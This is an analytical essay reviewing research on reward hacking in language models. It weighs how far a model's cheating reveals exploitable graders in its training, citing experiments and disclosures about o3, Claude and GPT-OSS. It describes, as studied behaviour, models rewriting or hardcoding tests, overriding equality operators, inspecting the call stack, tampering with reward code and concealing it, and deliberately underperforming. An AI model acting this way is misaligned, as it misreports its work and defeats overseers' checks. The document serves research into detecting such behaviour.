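In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning raises the rate of cheating, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and a set of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model sees descriptions of some trains, learns which are eastbound, and has to state the rule that makes a train eastbound, such as having a red car. It can avoid finding the rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. One grader checked only that the answer labelled each train correctly, so a list passed. The other renamed the trains before checking, so a real rule still worked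 but a list failed.

While training the model against the exploitable grader, the researchers also tracked how it would have scored under the strict one. The two scores rose together for about 250 steps. Then the strict score levelled off while the exploitable grader's score kept climbing, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. This is the clearest evidence that training against an exploitable grader can lead a model to cheat, although it comes from one small model, one kind of puzzle and one run with each grader.

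In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a similar experiment on coding agents. They trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in coding environments with exploitable graders. After only 50 training steps, its cheating rate on the contest problems in *ImpossibleBench* had risen from 3% to 38%.

Their control was ordinary training in fixing bugs. The software restored the original tests before scoring, so a model gained nothing by editing them. They ran this control on two variants of the model already taught to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. In one variant, cheating on the contest problems stayed at 0.5% after the ordinary training, compared with 52% after training with exploitable graders. In the other, it rose to 6.4% after the ordinary training, compared with 13% after training with exploitable graders. On the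 software projects in *ImpossibleBench*, the ordinary training reduced cheating in both variants.

Most of the cheating therefore seems to come from the exploitable environments rather than from reinforcement learning on code itself. This is less certain for the second variant, which still cheated about half as often when trained without those environments, so some models may learn to cheat without flawed rewards. Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only once per variant, and it used different tasks as well as safer graders.

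### When models barely learned to cheat

An exploitable grader doesn't always produce a cheating model. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Some exploits were as simple as putting a certain string in a comment, and each problem description hinted at the exploit. A secure grader scored the same answers, so the difference between the two scores gave a rough measure of cheating.

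EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt. The models' reward rose about five times faster than the measure of cheating. Some of the programs counted as cheating were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed. The models learned to cheat at a useful rate only when prompted to look for exploits.

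Qwen 3 models can learn to cheat under other conditions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on synthetic examples, after which it cheated on 3% of a separate set of programming problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 17%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older model specialised in code, the rate rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 41% after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The initial fine-tuning may explain why these models learned to cheat when EleutherAI's did not.

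The rate of cheating also depends on how easily a model can earn reward honestly. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. At first, both models rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. After about 10 training steps, they mostly went back to honest attempts, few of which passed. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and cheating became their main strategy.

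On easier problems, one model, Phi-4-mini, kept finding honest solutions and never returned to cheating. The other, Llama 3.2 3B, solved fewer problems and went back to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, and the lower the limit, the sooner cheating took over. Honest and dishonest passes competed in the same way in the example of eight attempts at one task. EleutherAI had picked Qwen 3 partly for its coding ability, so those models may have earned enough reward honestly that cheating added little, even with graders that had many exploitable flaws.

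### Why GPT-OSS picked up cheating more easily

EleutherAI next fine-tuned models without reinforcement learning, using 371 examples of 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. Because the two models did equally well when asked, they probably differ in their tendency to use exploits rather than their ability to find them. The before-and-after study of eight settings could not separate tendency from ability in this way.

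OpenAI's reinforcement learning may have already rewarded exploits, and the fine-tuning may have brought the habit back, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes reasoning models meant for agentic work, including web search and running Python, so OpenAI plausibly trained them on automatically graded code. Yet before any retraining, GPT-OSS 20B cheated on only 3% of the *ImpossibleBench* contest problems, though the prompt told it to stop if a test was wrong. But it often gamed the scoring on simple writing tasks whose prompts revealed how the answer would be scored.

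GPT-OSS may also generalise more from any fine-tuning. One could check by teaching both models a harmless habit, such as starting every program with a dated comment, on some kinds of problem and looking for it on others. If the habit spreads further in GPT-OSS, the difference between the models has little to do with cheating. A more direct test would be to fine-tune two versions of OLMo 3 on the same exploits, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. If the later version picks up cheating more readily, then how readily a model picks up cheating is evidence about its earlier training. Without such tests, the difference between Qwen and GPT-OSS is only weak evidence about how OpenAI trained its model.

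### From the general claim to a particular exploit

These experiments are fairly good evidence that models cheat more after reinforcement learning as developers practise it, especially on code, and that exploitable graders are one cause. It is therefore reasonable to suspect exploitable graders when a model like o3 keeps cheating on coding tasks.

These experiments give much less support for inferring which exploit earned reward in training, and R1-Zero shows how that inference can fail. In one of Thaman's data pipeline tasks, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never opened the trained model. R1-Zero then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. Its training consisted of questions with checkable answers, not jobs in a file system, so it must have worked out this exploit from the task in front of it, whatever general habit it brought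 from training. An observer who inferred from the exploit that DeepSeek-AI had trained it on data pipelines with the same careless check would be wrong.

Outsiders can miss a model's habit if they test it under only one set of conditions. With the same weights, GPT-5-mini listed trains by name in more than 80 of 1,000 of Helff's puzzles at high reasoning effort and in none at low effort.

Researchers can investigate open models further. Helff and colleagues found no such lists in 1,000 answers from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but 13 from OLMo 3.1, which was trained for longer with the same kind of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the settings for that training and separate reward curves for mathematics, code, instruction following and general quality. A researcher could rerun the training with one group of graders removed at a time and see which removal makes the lists disappear,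 but only OpenAI could do this for o3.

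## Other explanations for the same behaviour, and how to weigh them

Outsiders can't rerun o3's training with different graders, so they have to judge how likely its cheating would have been if no grader had rewarded it. Bayes' rule turns that judgement into a degree of confidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.6 if its training rewarded exploits and 0.2 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so seeing the model cheat raises even odds that its training rewarded exploits to 3 to 1, or 75%.

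The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An observer who is already 90% sure that some of a developer's graders were exploitable starts at 9 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to 27 to 1, or 96%. An observer who gives one particular exploit a 20% chance of having earned reward starts at 1 to 4, and equally strong evidence raises that only to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the specific claim is still more likely false than true.

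In the coding experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, one variant of GPT-OSS 20B cheated on contest problems about 100 times as often after training with exploitable graders as after ordinary training. The other variant cheated about twice as often. The two variants had learned the same written rules and differed mainly in the reason they had learned for following them. Each had only one control run, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that no single ratio applies to every model.

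Much of the disagreement about o3 and Claude is really about the 0.2, the chance that a model would cheat anyway.

### Text about cheating

Models can read about reward hacking long before reinforcement learning begins. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reading is enough to cause the behaviour. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that always exploits its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set demonstrated an exploit. They trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited gaming, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review. In their largest model, training on the documents about a Claude that exploits its rewards raised the rate of gaming from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the other set lowered it to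 3.5%.

Blatant cheating remained very rare. A smaller model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents, and realistic further training reduced that rate to about zero. The researchers also used about 150 million tokens of these documents, all at the end of pretraining, which is far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary text. Training on such documents is therefore a poor explanation on its own for a model that cheats in 30% of its RE-Bench runs.

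Training on documents can still prepare a model to cheat when cheating does earn reward. In the Meta study *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four open-weight models on documents about a testing system, then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that three known exploits could fool. All four models learned to cheat, but in different ways. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early with a code that signalled success, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes.

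Models can evidently settle on different exploits of the same grader. This weakens the idea that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models preferred different exploits in *ImpossibleBench* because the companies' graders had blocked different ones.

### Another model's habits

Developers often fine-tune a new model on an existing model's answers before reinforcement learning, and the new model can learn to cheat from those answers. *Countdown-Code* tested this with an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model gets the puzzle in one file and the checking code in another, and it can edit both. The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for example by making the check always return true.

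When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning with this exploitable check, only two learned to cheat. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions beforehand made several of the other six cheat too, including Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from those solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

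o4-mini seems to have passed on its method too. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check. A smaller Qwen model, which had learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason. Still, someone who watched the first model rewrite checks might be learning about o4-mini's habits, and perhaps about OpenAI's graders, rather than about the environment that Qwen had trained in.

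The grader still mattered, because the fine-tuned models almost never cheated until reinforcement learning with an exploitable check made cheating their usual behaviour. How often a model cheats may therefore be better evidence about its own graders than which exploit it uses.

A developer can also pass habits from its older models to new ones. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that companies may have retired most of their faulty environments but still train new models on reasoning recorded in them. In that case, a new model's cheating would partly reflect graders that the company no longer uses.

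### Milder shortcuts that spread

A model can also generalise from rewarded exploits to one that never earned reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. The model then got access to the code that computed its reward, a setting in which it had never trained. It tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) and hid the tampering in seven of those. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

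The second model never tampered in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was probably below 0.003%. Tampering in a given trial would therefore be at least 45 times as likely with the first model as with the second. An observer who saw it could correctly conclude that training had rewarded some kind of gaming, but it had not rewarded tampering. The setting was artificial, since the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. Even so, o3's habit of replacing scoring functions could have developed in a similar way, from shortcuts that didn't involve changing them.

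*Countdown-Code* found a more common form of this spread. Its models had learned to cheat mainly by rewriting a check or changing a puzzle, but on ordinary programming problems they hardcoded the visible test values.

Cheating doesn't spread equally to every kind of task. School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, consists of harmless tasks whose prompts reveal a scoring rule that is easy to game. One task asks for a thank-you note, which is scored by how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. Taylor and colleagues found that training on examples of such gaming led to other misaligned behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training in exploitable coding environments led to more gaming of these writing tasks, and found that it did so only slightly in GPT-OSS 20B. That model had often gamed the writing tasks before the training, which left less room for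 an increase.

### Training with accurate rewards

A model might learn to cheat even if its grader never rewards cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o-mini and coding problems that each included one wrong test. The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it special-cased them 28% of the time. They discarded those solutions and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest ones, leaving out the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model then special-cased more often than it had before fine-tuning.

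The reasoning in the training examples probably explains this. About half of the examples mentioned the test cases, and in about a third the model said it intended to pass them. Training reinforces the whole text of an attempt, so a model can learn to think about passing tests even from attempts that end in an honest solution. Something similar could happen in commercial training, because OpenAI reports that several leading models reason during training about what the grader will reward, without any special prompt.

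The post nevertheless describes this as "almost certainly not" the reason leading models cheat. The effect also seems to depend on how often a model already cheats. GPT-4.1 already cheated often, and training on the same examples made it cheat less. Such an effect can hardly explain how o3 came to cheat in every run of METR's fine-tuning task, though it could introduce some cheating that training with an exploitable grader then reinforces.

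Readers of the post proposed training on the answers alone, with the reasoning removed. If cheating no longer rose, the reasoning would be the cause.

### Exploits that the task suggests

Sometimes the task itself supplies the exploit, as METR's visible scoring code did for o3. In the Meta study, researchers gave fourteen models reference code that a cheating agent had written for other tasks. After seeing ten examples of the configuration-file exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Opus 4.7 copied the cruder exploit, which ends the test program early, at a rate of only 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse.

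A coding agent in a real project may also copy an exploit from an existing file or from another agent's work, so anyone who catches an agent cheating should check what code it had read. The reference code can't explain the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because both had the same kind of examples. Differences in their training probably explain it, but Opus 4.7's training may never have rewarded this exploit and may only have made the model more likely to follow examples.

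A model may also cheat because it has been given an impossible task and has no way to decline it. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents normally had to complete a fixed number of turns. When they could instead flag a task for a human and end the run, cheating on software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

So most of the OpenAI models' cheating on these projects depended on their having no accepted way to stop without finishing. They might cheat much less in a job where they can stop and ask. But a model could have learned to keep going no matter what in training environments that also lacked such an option, so the result doesn't rule out the graders as a cause.

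Hiding the tests removed most of the opportunity to cheat and brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

Instructions have less predictable effects. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports how often Claude Opus 4.6 cheated with and without an instruction not to. On impossible coding problems, the instruction lowered the rate from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, the rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%). An observer therefore can't correct for the prompt by subtracting a fixed amount.

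### Ordinary mistakes

A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may simply be wrong. *Countdown-Code* therefore counted such programs as cheating only if another model judged that they had copied test values or returned fixed answers. This judge's agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so some cases remain doubtful.

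The Meta team used a stricter rule, counting a program as cheating only if it contained one of the three known exploits, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. This rule excludes most honest mistakes, but it also misses other ways of cheating. For example, the Qwen models hardcoded some test values and passed the stricter grader too.

Ordinary error can't explain o3's worst exploits, because replacing an evaluator doesn't happen by accident. Error is a more plausible explanation when an agent reports unfinished work as finished, because the agent may have overlooked something.

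### Shortcuts that gain nothing

In the illustrative example, a model cheats with probability 0.2 even though no grader rewarded exploits. Suppose that 0.15 of this comes from the task, perhaps because the scoring code is visible or a test is impossible to pass, and 0.05 from everything else. If a shortcut gains nothing in the task, the 0.15 largely disappears, leaving about 0.05. Such shortcuts should also be rarer in models that were rewarded for exploits, with a probability of perhaps 0.3 instead of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 divided by 0.05, or 6, which turns even odds that training rewarded exploits into a probability of 86%. An observer would see these shortcuts half as often in models rewarded for exploits, but the ratio is twice the 3 given by the original probabilities.

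A model fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions might use o4-mini's shortcuts even where they gain nothing. A shortcut that gains nothing may therefore be evidence that the habit came from somewhere in training, but not that this developer's graders rewarded it.

Searching for oddities after the fact also lowers the ratio. Suppose there are 50 strange behaviours that an observer would take as a trace of training, and each has a 2% chance of appearing in a model for some other reason. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one appears is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Someone who reads thousands of transcripts looking for the strangest behaviour will usually find something to report, whatever the graders rewarded.

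METR's observation that o3 searched for missing answer files is weaker evidence about how o3 was trained because nobody had predicted the behaviour. Showing that models with other training histories rarely do the same would strengthen it.

### Which cases people report

Complaints from users are even harder to interpret. Suppose people use a model for a million coding sessions and post about one in every hundred sessions in which it cheats. If it cheats in 1% of sessions, there will be about 100 posts. If it cheats in 0.1%, there will be about 10. Either is enough to fill a thread of complaints, so seeing such a thread is about equally likely at both rates, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The number of posts could distinguish the two rates, but only for someone who knew how many sessions there had been and how often users post.

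*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* mentions some people who say that models constantly cheat in their experiments and others who say they never see it. The two groups probably give models different kinds of work, so neither group's experience shows how often models cheat overall.

Published transcripts are selected too. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* showed several examples of reasoning in which the model openly considered gaming the tests. A reader asked for about ten random ones, and the researchers drew ten. Only two were as suspicious as the published examples, one was borderline, and seven looked innocent. The researchers added this random sample to the post, and it gives a much better idea of what the model had learned from.

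Repeated anecdotes about one model add less evidence about its training than they seem to. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 96%. But ten stories about special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not independent, because they all concern a model with one training history. Together they can establish that the model has the habit. If 60% of models whose exploits were rewarded develop such a habit, and 20% of other models do, then even certainty that the model has it gives a likelihood ratio of 3, and more stories can't raise that ratio.

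A different kind of behaviour would add more evidence than another example of the same kind, especially if the rival explanations for it were different. For example, the hardcoded gradients that slowed Claude's program down are stronger evidence than another user's report of a hardcoded test, because a wish to get the best score doesn't explain the gradients well.

### Good behaviour as evidence

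Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of cheating if training rewarded exploits and 0.2 if it didn't. The probabilities of good behaviour are then 0.4 and 0.8, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so seeing good behaviour would lower a 50% prior that training rewarded exploits to 33%. This assumes that developers do nothing to remove the cheating habit once a model has learned it.

Suppose instead that later training suppresses the habit in four out of five models that have it, whatever its source. The probabilities of cheating are then 0.12 and 0.04, and those of good behaviour 0.88 and 0.96. Cheating is rarer but just as informative, because its ratio is still 3. Good behaviour is now almost worthless as evidence, because its ratio is 0.92, which lowers a 50% probability only to 48%.

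Developers can suppress a rewarded habit through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that it may or should exploit a loophole, then remove the instruction afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when told to. In *Countdown-Code*, it nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone, so anyone who tested only the finished model would have seen little sign that the grader was exploitable.

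A rewarded habit can also stay hidden because the tests don't bring it out. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model in 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the model attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, while the version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a harmful way to score well.

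Khursheed and colleagues found a similar split after training models in exploitable coding environments. The models that had first learned written rules cheated more on coding tasks than before, but they gamed the simple writing tasks less often than GPT-OSS 20B. An evaluator who used only the writing tasks would have concluded that they behaved better than GPT-OSS 20B.

Developers can miss such problems in their own models, and an outsider who sees no cheating in a few weeks of use has much less evidence than they do. After its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not detected misalignment that severe. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which training on human feedback made a model look aligned in chat but not in programming.

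### Careful developers and wrong answer keys

Even strong evidence that a developer's graders were exploitable would not show that the developer had been careless, because many errors can survive careful work. Expert mathematicians wrote the mathematics problems in FrontierMath, and others reviewed them for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports an estimate, from an AI-assisted review in May 2026, that about a third of the problems contained errors.

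The final count was higher. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and dropped another 12 in the corrected version released in June, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were slightly less common in the most difficult tier, where Epoch AI corrected or removed 38% of the problems, compared with 43% of the rest.

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath for testing models, not training them. If a developer trained a model on problems of this quality, the model would learn to cheat from the wrong answers only if it could also access the answer key or the checking code.

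Suppose a developer builds 10,000 tasks, of which 10% have wrong answers in the answer key and 1% leave the key where the model can reach it. If the two faults are unrelated, about 10 tasks will have both. A developer could therefore have a far lower error rate than FrontierMath originally had and still have some tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Nobody outside the companies knows whether so few tasks could teach a large model a lasting habit.

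The people who build training environments consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important measure of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". If nearly every developer has some exploitable graders despite such checks, evidence of one is almost no help in judging how careful a particular developer was. Leaving a known flaw in place would be much more damning, but we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer knew about the flaw.

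## What developers and environment builders disclosed

Some developers and builders of training environments have said what went wrong in training, and their statements can be used to check outsiders' inferences. The date of each statement matters because a correct inference is evidence of skill only if the person hadn't already read the developer's explanation. Suppose someone who can infer training from behaviour answers a yes-or-no question about it correctly 80% of the time, and someone who is guessing does so 50% of the time. A correct answer then favours skill by a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Anyone who has read the explanation will answer correctly with or without that skill, so the ratio is 1.

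### Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote in the system card that the model's special-casing "emerged as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training". In an online discussion of the card, one user described Claude hardcoding outputs for 1, 2 and 3, and remarked that the problem wasn't exclusive to training. Most public inference about this model came after Anthropic's explanation, so it is poor evidence that outsiders could have found the cause by themselves.

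Anthropic found the special-casing by scanning training transcripts with automated classifiers. Ordinary conversations would probably not have revealed it. Anthropic ran a similar check on the model's reasoning in 9,833 conversations and found no reward hacking. If that check missed nothing, the true rate on such prompts was probably below about 0.03%.

Anthropic knew before release that Claude special-cased tests, and had reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. The cheating rate that users saw therefore probably understates how strong the tendency was during training.

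Anthropic also advised developers to ask the model for general solutions. Its later tests suggest that this didn't always help. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports results on coding tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, for instance by putting a bug in a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on 78% of them with no special instructions and on 80% when told not to hardcode and to report any faulty test. The same instructions cut the rate from 51% to 19% for Opus 4 and from 51% to 7% for Sonnet 4.

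The May card also gives cheating rates from two of Anthropic's own training environments, which developers rarely publish:

| Model | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 2% |

Even someone inside Anthropic who looked at only one of these environments would have badly misjudged how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated. The figures don't include how many cheating attempts earned reward, and Anthropic doesn't describe the environments or explain why the rates differ so much.

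On a set of difficult coding problems, the rate of reward hacking also fell, from 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to below 10% for its successors. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had picked problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to cheat. Other models will usually cheat less on such a set, even if they cheat just as much on other problems.

Anthropic had changed its training between the two generations. It closed loopholes in the environments, made the reward signal harder to game, and trained human reviewers to recognise hacks. It also rewrote the environments' instructions to match more closely what was rewarded. In some environments the two had presumably conflicted, so a model could lose reward by following the instructions. Users could see the hardcoding, but they could hardly have inferred from it that some of the instructions were faulty.

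Because the cause of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour is known, the model can be used to test which signs are reliable. One of the impossible tasks asked for a function that calculates integrals, and the last of its four tests expected a wrong value. Claude wrote a correct solution and couldn't find the reason that test failed. It then added special cases for all four tests, although only one was failing. The other three special cases gained nothing, which makes them out-of-place shortcuts, and in this case the shortcuts did come from a habit learned from reward. One example can't show how often such signs mislead, but it is some evidence that they are reliable.

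The method of cheating seems to be a less reliable sign. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4 wrote code that searched the call stack, Python's record of which functions are running, for the name of a test, and returned the expected error only when that test was running. o3 also searched the call stack, to find the answer that METR's grader had calculated. Models from two companies used much the same technique, so a reader can't identify one company's graders from it.

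### A rumour about o3 and a report from OpenAI

OpenAI had not yet released o3 when Anthropic published the Claude card, but a rumour was circulating that o3 or its predecessor o1 had overwritten Python's equality operators to pass tests. On 10 March 2025, OpenAI published *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, which describes cheating during the training of a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model trained on partly written software projects, with instructions to make all the unit tests pass. It discovered two exploits that affected nearly all of its training environments. Each exploit spread until staff noticed it and fixed the bugs by hand, and the cheating rate then fell sharply.

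An exploit that works in almost every training environment suggests a fault in something the environments share, such as the software that runs the tests. Cheating on many kinds of task may therefore come from one such fault rather than thousands of carelessly written graders, and a single repair could have closed the loophole in nearly all the environments.

The repairs also make it harder to date a flaw from a model's behaviour, because a habit can outlast the exploit that taught it.

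The March report supports the rumour's general claim that OpenAI's reasoning models had exploited tests in training, but not the detail about equality operators. That detail gained some support in June 2025, when METR published its example of the released o3 overriding the equality operator. If the rumour came from inside OpenAI, the match suggests that o3 had used this exploit in training and kept it. The match is much weaker evidence of this if the rumour came from someone who had watched o1 or guessed at a trick that many Python programmers know. Nobody has traced the rumour, so it remains weak evidence that this particular exploit earned reward.

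METR's article on o3 discussed OpenAI's research, so METR knew that a similar model had cheated during training. Its broader conclusion, that o3 had learned to cheat in training, was therefore not independent of OpenAI's disclosure. METR seems to have based its more specific suggestion, that o3 had practised in environments with stored answers, on o3's behaviour alone.

OpenAI also gave METR limited access to o3's reasoning. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. The flagged reasoning closely matched what o3 had described in its output, which makes it less likely that METR had misread the transcripts. But the reasoning came from METR's tests, not from training, so it couldn't show which graders had rewarded cheating.

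Transluce published its explanations for o3's invented tool results in April 2025. That August, in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI partly endorsed one of them, that grading was to blame. OpenAI had read Transluce's report, so its agreement was not independent confirmation. But OpenAI could compare the explanations with its own records, and it had little reason to endorse an unflattering account that those records contradicted.

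### How reasoning about grading grew during o3's training

The most detailed disclosure about o3 came in March 2026, eleven months after the model's release. OpenAI studied what it calls metagaming, meaning reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when the task doesn't mention either. The researchers examined versions of o3 saved during part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety or alignment training.

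The model wrote more about being tested as training continued. In alignment evaluations, the share of samples that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stretch of training contained no alignment environments. In capability evaluations, that share stayed at zero. The broader category of metagaming rose in both types of evaluation. Longer reasoning can't explain all of this, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length hardly changed.

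In one scenario, the model had filled in a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It considered giving the board different answers and reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation". That remark is hard to explain as confusion about the task. But the rate of misaligned actions in this scenario ended close to where it started, so the model thought more about reward without behaving worse overall.

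The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there. Nine months earlier, METR had observed o3 searching for answer files that didn't exist, and suspected that training had contributed to this. OpenAI has now shown that a closely related kind of searching became more common during training. However, a model might look for a grader just to find out what the task requires, not to find the answers.

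OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in any of the training environments over the same stretch of training. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the model reasoned more about grading because training rewarded cheating. Earlier training might have rewarded more cheating, or OpenAI's checks might have missed some. But reasoning about grading could also have helped the model pass honestly.

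As an invented example, suppose a model solves 200 of 1,000 tasks when it doesn't think about grading. When it does, it considers what hidden tests might check, writes more careful code, and solves 220. It also passes one more by cheating. Training would make this reasoning more common, almost entirely because of the 20 extra honest passes. OpenAI similarly describes metagaming as a broad category of reasoning that is useful for earning reward.

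A preoccupation with scoring is therefore good evidence that a model was trained heavily against graders, but weaker evidence that those graders were exploitable. A model could become preoccupied with scoring while training against sound graders, then cheat when a task like METR's let it see the scoring code. That would fit o3's much higher cheating rate on RE-Bench, where the code was visible.

Training between the end of this reinforcement learning and release changed the model's behavior again, but the effects varied by test. When a coding task was impossible, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would supposedly block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share of samples in which the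 model deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

An evaluator who had only the log test would have thought the released o3 was nearly free of the tendency, while one who had only the coding test would have thought safety training had barely reduced it. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way in the log test or only stopped writing that reasoning down. Either way, the released o3, like the partly repaired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is unreliable evidence of what its reinforcement learning had produced.

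### What environment builders told Epoch AI

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026, provide a separate check because they draw on people across the industry rather than one company's account of its own model. The 18 interviewees worked at startups that sell environments, at leading AI companies and at smaller, newer ones. Nine spoke to the interviewers and nine answered in writing. They did not discuss o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their answers show which flaws are common but not which were present in either model's training.

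Reward hacking was their main concern about quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Startups that sell environments have an interest in stressing quality, but a researcher at one of the smaller AI companies, which buy environments, gave the same answer.

That researcher also described how models find stored solutions. If a builder makes a coding task by undoing a real bug fix but leaves the project's full version history in place, a model can look up the fix there and copy it.

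Such an environment would teach the kind of search that METR saw in o3. The interviews make METR's explanation more plausible because they show that some training environments in the industry contained their own answers, but they don't show that OpenAI's did.

Several interviewees wanted tasks to be easy enough for a model to pass at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never passes might be impossible, so one founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

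Like any filter based on pass rates, this rule could let some broken tasks through. If 2% of attempts at an impossible task pass by cheating, the chance of at least one pass is about 73% in 64 attempts and about 92% in 128. Once an attempt passes, nobody has a reason to ask a second person to solve the task.

Developers may also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. That would limit how long a common exploit earns reward on any one task, but the model could carry the habit over to the harder tasks that replace it. 1a3orn's argument that models train mostly on tasks they usually fail relies partly on these interviews, so the argument and the interviews are not independent evidence.

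Barber and Denain found that companies also use environments to produce fine-tuning examples, by keeping the attempts that succeed. An exploitable grader would let cheating into those examples, as happened with o4-mini's solutions in *Countdown-Code*. One founder said that companies trailing the leaders are more likely to use environments this way. Environment builders often don't know how customers use their work, so even a builder who knows that a task is flawed may not know whether any model was trained on it.

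According to Barber and Denain, models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. This is consistent with the fall in cheating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude 4 models. It doesn't necessarily mean that graders have improved, since other training can suppress reward hacking.

### Faults that aren't loopholes

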